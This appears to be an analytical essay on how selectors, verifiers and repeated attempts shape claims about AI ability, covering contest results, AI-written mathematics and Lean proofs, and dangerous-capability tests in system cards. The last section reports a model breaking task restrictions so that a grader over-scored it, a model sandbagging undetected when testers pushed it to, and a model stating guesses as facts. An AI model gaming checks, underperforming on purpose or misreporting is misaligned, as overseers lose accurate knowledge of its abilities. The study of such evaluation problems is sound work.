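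On JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b raised accuracy from 24.0% with voting to 36.7% when it could reason freely about the candidates. It might have scored far higher by answering the problems directly, which Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Half of the problems were altered versions of the originals, and the researchers kept these only if gpt-oss-120b had solved them. Its direct score on that half would therefore be close to 100%, while the small models' coverage across the whole benchmark was 41.8%. Its direct score on the original problems is unknown.

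*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses another measure, verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. The study tested 37 models and found that gains were largest when the generator and verifier came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. This is useful for choosing a selector, but a large gain doesn't show whether the verifier is solving the problems itself. A verifier that did so and accepted only matching answers would also have a large gain, because the formula subtracts the generator's accuracy and not the verifier's.

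A strong selector can also make generators look closer in ability. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to check answers from generators of different strengths. Weak and medium-strength generators gained the most and closed much of their gap to the stronger ones. A comparison of generators should therefore also include their scores without the selector.

### OpenAI's twelve out of twelve

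The same question arises with OpenAI's result at the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the collegiate programming contest. Its system solved all twelve problems, while the best human team solved eleven. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that the system had the same five hours as the teams and that the official judge graded its programs the same way.

OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), says that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was right for eleven problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 wrote all eleven of those programs. The hardest problem took nine submissions, and the experimental model wrote the program that passed.

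This is strong evidence about the whole system. On eleven of the twelve problems, the system picked a correct program before getting any feedback from the judge on that problem, so its selected accuracy with one submission per problem was 92%. The models could run their code but had no internet access, as Willison later confirmed. The twelfth success is weaker evidence because it came after the judge had rejected eight submissions.

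The result is much weaker evidence of what GPT-5 can do alone. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) credited it with "first-try correct solutions", but that means the system's first submission, which was not necessarily GPT-5's first attempt. *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World’s Best Coders* (Crouse, 2025) reports that both models made multiple attempts. The Algorithmic Bridge noted at the time that OpenAI had not disclosed how many.

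Suppose GPT-5 wrote 20 programs per problem, each with a 20% chance of being right. At least one would be right on about 99% of problems, and a perfect selector would submit a right one first. But someone who asked GPT-5 for a single program would get a wrong one 80% of the time. GPT-5's actual success rate per program may have been much higher, but the contest shows only that it solved eleven of the twelve problems at least once in an unknown number of attempts.

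The experimental model's own score is missing too. It solved the one problem GPT-5 didn't, so it could plausibly have solved most of the others and used its solutions to check GPT-5's. If it could have solved all twelve alone, GPT-5's programs added speed at most. Crouse writes that the experimental model solved that last problem on its second attempt, which is consistent with nine submissions if GPT-5 wrote most of the earlier ones, but OpenAI published no breakdown.

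Google's entry solved ten problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes several Gemini agents that each proposed a program, ran tests, and revised their work using all the attempts so far. The organisers confirmed that the submitted programs were correct but did not check the system that produced them. The two-problem difference between OpenAI and Google is between whole systems, so it can't show which company had the better generator.

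### Systems that rewrite their candidates

When a system revises its programs, the one it submits may not be among the original candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa studied this in September 2026 with a method called Verify–Repair–Reselect. The model checks its candidates against a list of requirements. If all of them score poorly, or if too many checks are inconclusive, it writes three more: a repair of the best candidate, a repair of the runner-up, and a solution using a new approach. For programming problems, the system discards new programs that don't compile, fail the public tests or duplicate earlier ones. It then chooses between the original winner and any new candidates that remain.

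Tomihari and Ichikawa compared this with selection alone on 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, starting from five programs per problem.

| Number of problems | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the first five programs | 938 | 840 |
| Solved by selection alone | 924 | 829 |
| Solved with rewriting | 938 | 839 |
| Solved with rewriting but not covered at first | 18 | 7 |

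Gemma's final score equals its original coverage, which could be mistaken for perfect selection. In fact, the system solved 18 problems for which all five original programs were wrong, and failed 18 for which at least one was right. With rewriting, the formula for selected accuracy needs a second term:

accuracy = coverage × success rate on covered tasks + (1 − coverage) × success rate on uncovered tasks

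For Gemma, coverage is 88.9%, and the success rate is 98.1% on covered problems and 15.4% on uncovered ones. Covered problems contribute 87.2 points to the overall success rate, and uncovered problems contribute 1.7.

These recoveries may not all be due to the checker's criticism, because the system also got up to three extra attempts. If Gemma had a 5% chance of solving each uncovered problem on a fresh attempt, three more attempts would solve 14% of them without any feedback. The selection-only baseline added no new candidates, so it can't separate the two effects. Rewriting also didn't consistently improve on selection alone. Across two models and eight benchmarks, it did better in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in three. Some differences were tiny, such as a 2.5-point gain that equals one problem out of 40.

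Coverage still sets an upper limit if it includes the rewritten candidates, so evaluators should measure it both before and after rewriting. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's experiments, one model wrote, checked and repaired all the answers, so the score measured what that model could do with extra computation. If a stronger model did the repairs, it could discard a weak candidate and write its own solution. To learn whether the weaker model contributed anything, evaluators would have to run the stronger model without those candidates, using the same amount of computation.

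## Claims to have solved open problems in mathematics

Every test described so far had an answer key, a set of tests or a marking scheme for grading the answers. An unsolved problem has none of these. When a model produces a proof for one, its developer has to judge whether the proof is right before announcing it, as a grader would. Until outside mathematicians read the proof, the selector's judgement is the only one available.

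Developers also choose which problems to report. A contest score includes the failures, but an announcement about open problems may list only the successes. Readers therefore need both the solve rate (the share of attempted problems that the system solved) and the precision (the share of accepted or announced solutions that are right). A system that tries 1,000 problems and announces ten solutions, nine of them right, has a precision of 90% and a solve rate of 0.9%.

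### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a test for AI developers with ten questions that resembled open problems (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). The group already had the answers but kept them encrypted. The questions were lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger proofs, from papers the group had written but not released. Anyone could try them for a week.

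The organisers had tried some models themselves. Scientific American reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, at about the time the organisers released their solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company produced them. Staff prompted successive versions of a model that was still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and by the company's estimate later versions solved at least three more. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising earlier. They had the model exchange messages with ChatGPT to verify and format the proofs, and asked the model to clarify some proofs after hearing from experts. For some problems, they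 chose the best of a few attempts by human judgement.

Six days later, OpenAI believed that five of its proofs (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. Several others were still under review. It had first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also reports that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs, seemed to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them.

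The score of five out of ten is based on selected answers from a system that included OpenAI's staff, ChatGPT and the experts who commented on drafts. OpenAI did not report how many attempts were made per problem or what share of the problems one version of the model could solve alone. The company acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

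The selection seems to have been fairly good. OpenAI at some point rated six proofs as likely to be right, and five of those ratings still stood on 20 February. But its staff rejected the proof of problem 2 only after they could read commentary by people who already knew the answer. Nobody could write such commentary for a truly open problem, so a similar mistake might go unnoticed for much longer.

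The organisers set no rules for the first round and did not grade the answers, but they ran the second as a formal benchmark. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they tested and graded four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that academic teams had built on publicly available models. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. In this benchmark, the developer no longer decides which results count as successes. An academic team's system may still choose which of its own proofs to submit, and the grade would then also reflect that choice.

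### Google DeepMind and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. Google DeepMind ran its system, Aletheia, on 700 that the database listed as open. A model screened the answers, and human experts evaluated those that remained. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the system addressed 13 problems. It found apparently new solutions to five by itself and located existing solutions to the other eight in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four autonomously.

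The system found new solutions to fewer than 1% of the problems, but this solve rate doesn't measure how well the screening model worked. Experts read the answers that passed the screen and judged 13 to be useful. If 20 answers had passed, the screening model's precision would be 65%. If 200 had passed, it would be 6.5%, and the experts would have had to read and reject 187 answers.

Even a good verifier is likely to have low precision in a search like this, because so few of the answers are right. Suppose a system writes one answer to each of 700 problems, and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows how precision depends on the number of right answers.

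| Right answers among 700 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 315 | 35 | 90% |
| 70 | 63 | 63 | 50% |
| 14 | 13 | 69 | 16% |
| 7 | 6 | 69 | 8% |

A developer who tested this verifier on contest problems, where perhaps half of the proofs are right, would greatly overestimate how well it would do on open problems.

Despite its low precision, the verifier is a good way to find candidates for human review. If 14 of the 700 answers are right, it cuts the number experts have to read to about 82 and loses only one or two of the right ones. Its verdicts are a poor basis for announcing results without that review.

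Experts also have to judge how significant a correct answer is. An answer can be correct but already known, or correct only because the database worded the problem carelessly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives examples from January 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs of several Erdős problems and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated them into Lean. Problem 397 had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods. Lean can verify such proofs, but people have to search the literature to find out whether they are new.

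The eight problems with known solutions show that the label "open" can be wrong. A database lists a problem as open when its editors know of no solution, so a solve rate on listed problems reflects both solving problems and finding existing solutions. Both are useful, but only new solutions support a claim to have solved an open problem.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts covered about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full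 solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

Some of the results are major. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where the zeros could lie.

The solve rate depends on which problems a company poses. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Nobody has shown that the two sets of problems were equally hard, so the fall to 9% doesn't mean that the model got worse.

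OpenAI published less about how it had obtained and selected the results. The company said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In that time, an agent given a single prompt can try and discard many approaches, much as o3 tested its own programs before submitting them. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computation. OpenAI provided prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

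The announcement gives no rule for deciding which results to release. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that readers could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go before Lean checked it or worked through many rounds, and that the failure rate was unknown. The 4,000 figure partly fills the second gap, since it shows that about nine problems in ten led to no released result. But it doesn't separate the problems on which the model gave up from those on which it claimed a proof that OpenAI then rejected. Without that breakdown, outsiders can't estimate the precision of the model's own claims or of OpenAI's checks.

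A hypothetical example shows why the rejected proofs matter. Suppose the model wrote correct proofs for 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrong proofs for the other 3,650, and OpenAI's checks passed every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. The release would then include about 37 wrong results among 387, or nearly one in ten. If the model had instead given no proof for most of the problems it couldn't solve, the same checks would have passed only a few wrong proofs.

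### Errors found after the release

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which they describe as normal in frontier mathematics.

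The three withdrawals amount to less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. This percentage includes only errors that people had found, and specialists can take months to read a long proof, so it isn't an error rate. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

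Checking a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts would give a better estimate of the rate of fatal errors than waiting for complaints, because mathematicians will probably read the famous results first and may never read the obscure ones. If specialists read 50 randomly chosen manuscripts closely and found no fatal error, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The withdrawals also show how one error can spread when papers build on each other. The model's 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem concerns whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed at the time. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, there would be an 86% chance that all three were. A reader who checked only the 62 pages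 could miss an error in either of the other two papers.

### What Lean checks

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof assistant Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about learning and using Lean. The post explains which questions people must answer before they can treat such a manuscript's main result as proved.

A Lean file contains a formal statement of exactly what is to be proved, and a proof of it. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement. It accepts any grammatically well-formed statement, even if it is false or not what the author meant.

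Xena's example is a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it can pass.

This mistake would be harmless to someone trying to prove the theorem, because every attempt would fail until somebody noticed that the statement allows zero. But a system trying to disprove it could give a = b = c = 0 as a counterexample, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof of the statement as written. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Reviewers should check that each one disproves the conjecture as mathematicians understand it.

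The opposite risk is that a formal statement is too weak. If it adds an assumption that the original problem doesn't have, a system may prove the easier version. Lean will accept that proof because it is correct, even though it doesn't solve the original problem.

Once the statement is settled, somebody has to run the code, which can be hard for the largest proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it, then succeeded on a machine Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code must also not contain "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof and lets an unfinished file run.

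Lean is a program too, and it can have bugs. In August 2026, researchers reported faults in the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, in response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them. One, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind that proof is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language. A fault in the compiler used for one is unlikely to affect the other, so checking a proof with both gives the independence that two language-model judges often lack.

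Some people had worried that AI agents would exploit kernel bugs instead of proving theorems. Breitner, who created the proof checker con-leche, had seen no agent try this without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### Matching the formal statement to the problem

Xena found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, or 13%, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In some cases, the code proves only intermediate results. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The corollary is correct and, in Xena's view, already impressive, but the proof of the full conjecture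 depends on the written argument, which Lean has not checked.

For the other results, people still need to check that the problem as mathematicians posed it, the theorem in the paper and the statement in the code all match. By mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for the whole release, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures. Even when all three match, the written proof may contain errors that the code does not, because Lean checks only the code. The theorem would still be true, but mathematicians could learn a faulty step from the paper.

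The comparison is easy when the statement is short and uses definitions that experts have already checked. The code for OpenAI's zeta result states the theorem in nine lines and takes its definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Leech and colleagues concluded that this made a rigged statement unlikely.

Other statements need thousands of lines of new definitions before they can be written in Lean. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

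The best evidence that Axiom's statement is right, according to the same post, is that the system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left one of those groups off, the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. A proof doesn't rule out every mistake, however, because a definition that was too loose could let extra objects onto the list, making the theorem weaker than intended but still true.

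Errors in formal statements are common, even when people write them carefully. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, search the translations for mistakes.

| Result of the audit | Theorems |
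|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean translation | 11 |
| Missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |

The researchers fixed the 11 mistakes before releasing the set. In the seven other cases, the theorem as printed was false, mostly because the paper had left out a trivial assumption. A literal translation would have been impossible to prove, so the translator had to work out the intended theorem.

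Google DeepMind's FormalConjectures collection had 3,604 formal statements in October 2026, and contributors had made 511 corrections to faulty ones. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one. A system that searches such a collection for problems it can solve will tend to find the faulty statements first, since a careless omission often makes a hard problem easy. Faulty statements could therefore be much more common among the problems it solves than in the collection as a whole.

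### What a sound checker changes

With a sound checker, false positives no longer limit the accuracy that extra attempts can achieve. In the earlier example of a hard task, where 1% of attempts succeed, a selector with a 10% false-positive rate levelled off at 8% accuracy. Now suppose the system must translate each proof into Lean and manages this for only 30% of the correct ones. The search takes longer, because each attempt has only a 0.3% chance of producing a proof that Lean accepts. But after 1,000 attempts, the chance of having at least one such proof is 95%, and that proof is certain to establish the formal statement.

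A mistake in the formal statement affects every attempt at that problem. If the statement is too weak, every accepted proof proves the wrong thing, and checking the proofs with more kernels won't help. But people need to check each statement only once, no matter how many proofs the system tries, which is far less work than reading every proof. They can also finish this check before the search begins, when nobody has a result to defend.

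Earlier, on 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by its Astra model to ten open problems, all with Lean certificates, so readers could concentrate on checking the ten statements. Some manuscripts in the October release have no Lean code, so readers have to judge the whole proofs, some of which rest on other unchecked papers.

If the statements are right and the checker is sound, a failure means that the system never produced an acceptable formal proof. By 2 October 2026, for example, Axiom Math's prover had produced accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. The next best system had proved 34, and no other system had proved a theorem that Axiom's had missed. A better selector could not have raised the combined total above 40, because none of the submitted proofs settled the other ten.

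## Safety tests that claim a model cannot do something

AI developers also use test scores to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Policies at Anthropic and OpenAI call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of ability in areas such as biological weapons or automated AI research. A score below that level supports releasing the model without those safeguards.

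A weak selector can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model produces at least one right answer on 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the selector picks a right answer on only half of those tasks, so the system scores 20%. A developer can still claim that the system solves at least 20% of the tasks, because a better selector would only raise the score. But if the safety threshold is 30%, the model would pass the test even though someone with a better selector could use it to solve up to 40% of the tasks.

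Grading errors also affect claims of inability in the opposite way from claims of ability. A grader that passes wrong answers overstates a model's ability, which makes a claim of inability more cautious. In a safety test, a grader that fails right answers is more dangerous because it hides the model's successes.

### How system cards count attempts

Anthropic's 2025 *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 use different measures for different kinds of task. The table gives examples.

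| Test | Model | Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues that take over an hour | Opus 4 | Average of 10 runs | Over 50% of 42 issues | 40% |
| Software issues that take over an hour | Opus 4.5 | Average of 10 runs | Over 50% of 45 issues | 47% |
| Finding near-duplicate data | Opus 4 | Share of 46 trials that succeeded | 20% | 33% |
| Speeding up model training | Opus 4 | Average | 4× | 3.0× |
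| Speeding up low-level code | Opus 4.5 | Best run | 100× | 252× |
| Improving a weaker model's results | Opus 4.5 | Best run | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Small AI research projects | Opus 4.5 | Weighted average over tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Cybench security challenges | Opus 4 | pass@30 | None | 56% |
| Cybench security challenges | Opus 4.5 | Average single attempt | None | 82% |

The software issues are the hardest ones in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's threshold is for a model that can "reliably" complete most of them, so an average is a reasonable measure. Opus 4.5 averaged 47%, fewer than two issues short of the threshold. A gain of 4 points would have been enough to reach it, and Kim and colleagues later raised the model's score on the full benchmark by 6.7 points with repeated attempts and a selector. OpenAI's audit also found that some of the benchmark's tests reject working patches. The 47%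 is therefore weak evidence about what a system built on Opus 4.5 could do.

Whether a model passes a threshold in the AI research tests can depend on whether evaluators use its average or its best run. On average, Opus 4 was below the threshold for speeding up model training, but its best runs were above it. Opus 4.5's best run passed the threshold for improving a weaker model, but its average did not. Users can easily time a program, so they could run the model several times and keep the fastest result. The best run is therefore closer to what a user would get in speed tests, but it tends to improve with more runs, so readers need to know how many there were.

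For cyber tasks, Anthropic generally counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. It set no formal threshold because its policy had none for cyber abilities. The two Cybench results in the table aren't directly comparable because Opus 4 had 30 attempts per challenge and Opus 4.5 had one. If the challenges were equally hard, the improvement was larger than the 26-point difference between the two results.

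Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them no longer includes the automated AI research tests. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of those tests. Anthropic instead argues that the model can't replace its researchers, and its main evidence is that staff who used the model daily found that it fell short. Anthropic also reports that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of research.

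Among other weaknesses, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and that it failed to verify important claims. A good separate checker might catch some of these errors, so the claim of inability applies to the model as staff used it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail about repeated attempts at cyber tasks than at AI research tasks. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts. It solved 88.0% on the first attempt, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved nine of ten long cyber scenarios at least once but succeeded in 59% of attempts on average.

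For AI research, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 78% of 41 debugging problems from the company's own experiments, below the level that would indicate "High" capability. It doesn't say how many attempts that score is based on. This omission matters more for AI research, where OpenAI still claims that Astra falls short, than for cyber tasks, where it concluded that the model had reached the company's highest risk level.

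Companies can score the same test in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws, with five attempts per flaw. OpenAI pooled the progress from all five attempts, so two partial successes could add up to a higher score. Anthropic reported the average progress per attempt, the share of steps completed in three randomly chosen attempts, and the number of complete successes.

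### When the user can recognise success

Coverage is the right measure of risk when a user can easily tell whether an attempt worked, because the user then acts as the selector. Many cyber challenges work this way because a successful attempt returns a hidden string that the model could not otherwise obtain. If a model succeeds once in 30 attempts, a user can discard the 29 failures with little effort.

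Anthropic similarly argues that even a moderate success rate could help someone attacking web applications, because failed attempts have few consequences. OpenAI applies the same logic when it tests its safeguards against repeated attempts to get around them. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts, because an attacker can use the one reply that helps and ignore the refusals.

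When right answers are hard to recognise, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) overstates what the user can do. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 3% chance of being right and the user makes 30 attempts. Coverage is then 60%, but a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks at random succeeds only 3% of the time. A selector that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises this to about 21%. The risk is closer to 21% than to 3% or 60%, provided that nobody has a better selector.

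Evaluators should use the best selector that a capable user could plausibly have, such as a stronger model, a simulation or an expert. Letting the model choose among its own answers is a poor substitute if an expert could choose much better.

In biology, Mythos 5.1 made scaling mistakes and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. An expert and a novice could therefore receive the same plans, with the same coverage, and get very different results.

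AI research includes both kinds of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos 5.1 was especially strong where success had a clear measure and feedback was plentiful, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. It was below expert level on tasks that needed more judgement, such as open-ended research. METR suspects that in much real AI research, feedback is sparser and takes more resources to get than in the usual tests. Coverage is a good guide to what a lab could gain on tasks with clear measures and plentiful feedback, but less so on open-ended research, where a lab can't easily try 100 directions and keep the best.

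### The case against relying on coverage alone

Coverage, the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one of several attempts, can be high from guessing alone. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions with four options each, and its threshold is an expert score of 80%. Ten random guesses per question would include the right answer 94% of the time, so a model with no biology knowledge would pass the threshold on coverage. For such tests, accuracy on one attempt is much more informative.

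The number of attempts may also be unrealistic. A model can fail 30 times in a test environment without consequences, but Anthropic notes that real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts. It also notes that success in at least one of many attempts may not help novices who need the model to do everything, although it could help experts. A pass@30 score is therefore a better measure of the risk from an expert who can test attempts privately than from a novice working against a live system.

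With repeated attempts, a model can also exploit faults in the test. Some versions of Anthropic's test of speeding up low-level code restricted which changes the model could make. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reports that its software kept prompting the model to look for further improvements, which often led it to break those restrictions. The grader didn't reject the resulting programs, so their scores were too high. Anthropic stopped using the restricted versions. A measure that keeps only the best run is especially vulnerable to this problem, because one undetected violation can determine the score.

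Such errors make a claim of inability more cautious, but a developer that treats every lucky or invalid success as a dangerous ability may restrict useful work for no gain in safety. The errors also make it harder to notice when a model becomes more dangerous, since a test that every model passes can't show which are more dangerous. Reporting the average alongside coverage, as Irregular did, helps with both problems.

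### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a developer runs a model 100 times on one dangerous task and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. That chance is 5% when p is about 3%. At 95% confidence, the test rules out only success rates above about 3%.

A success rate of 3% may sound harmless, but the chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts would be

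1 − 0.97^100 = 95%

The two 95% figures match because they come from the same calculation. If a success rate produces 100 failures in a row only 5% of the time, it produces at least one success in 100 attempts the other 95% of the time. The table shows how many failures in a row it takes to rule out lower success rates.

| Attempts in the test, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
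|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

A model that fails a challenge all 30 times in a pass@30 test could still have a success rate of up to 9.5% on that challenge. To be 95% confident that a user with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a developer would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

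These figures are upper limits on the success rate, so the true rate after 100 failures may be zero. If every success rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts would be about 50%. Evidence that the model can't do a necessary step of the task would lower that chance.

The calculation also applies to one task at a time. If a model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks and fails them all, its average success rate is probably below 3%, but its rate on any one task could be far higher, because a model that can solve a task half the time could easily fail a single attempt. Failures in a safety test with few attempts per task are therefore weak evidence that the model can't do any of the tasks.

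### Getting full performance from a model

More attempts help show that a model cannot do something only if the test brings out the model's full ability. The 3% limit applies only to the prompt, tools and computing budget used in the test. A user with better tools may have a much higher success rate. OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists further prompting, extra training and longer runs as ways to get better performance from a model.

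Refusals can also make a model look less able than it is. On the biology test with 60 questions, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal or partly withheld answer as a success, which raised the score to 90%. These figures imply 38 right answers, 16 full or partial refusals and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's method is the most cautious of these three ways of scoring and suits a claim of inability, because someone who gets round the refusals may get correct answers from the model.

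A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to do this and avoid detection, it succeeded. This doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its safety tests. If it had, the statistical limit would mean little, because a model that deliberately fails 100 times can succeed on the next attempt.

A developer can act on this uncertainty before resolving it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities, and it strengthened its safeguards without waiting to settle the question. One verified success can establish an ability that no number of failed tests could fully rule out. Later tests gave direct evidence of this kind when Astra broke into well-protected software.

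Outside evaluators face the same problem with less time and access. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 before their release. Anthropic's summaries list the areas tested, including cyber and biological risks, but give no scores or numbers of attempts, so readers can't tell how strongly the institute's results support Anthropic's claims.

METR's statement in the Mythos 5.1 card is more detailed. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran three tests, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It called the assessment preliminary and did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. The statement gives no rule for how many attempts an evaluator should make, nor the number METR made.

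METR concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. This claim is narrower than saying the model could never complete such a project, and a few failed attempts can support it better. METR also used a source it couldn't disclose to gain confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, so outsiders can't check that part of its reasoning.
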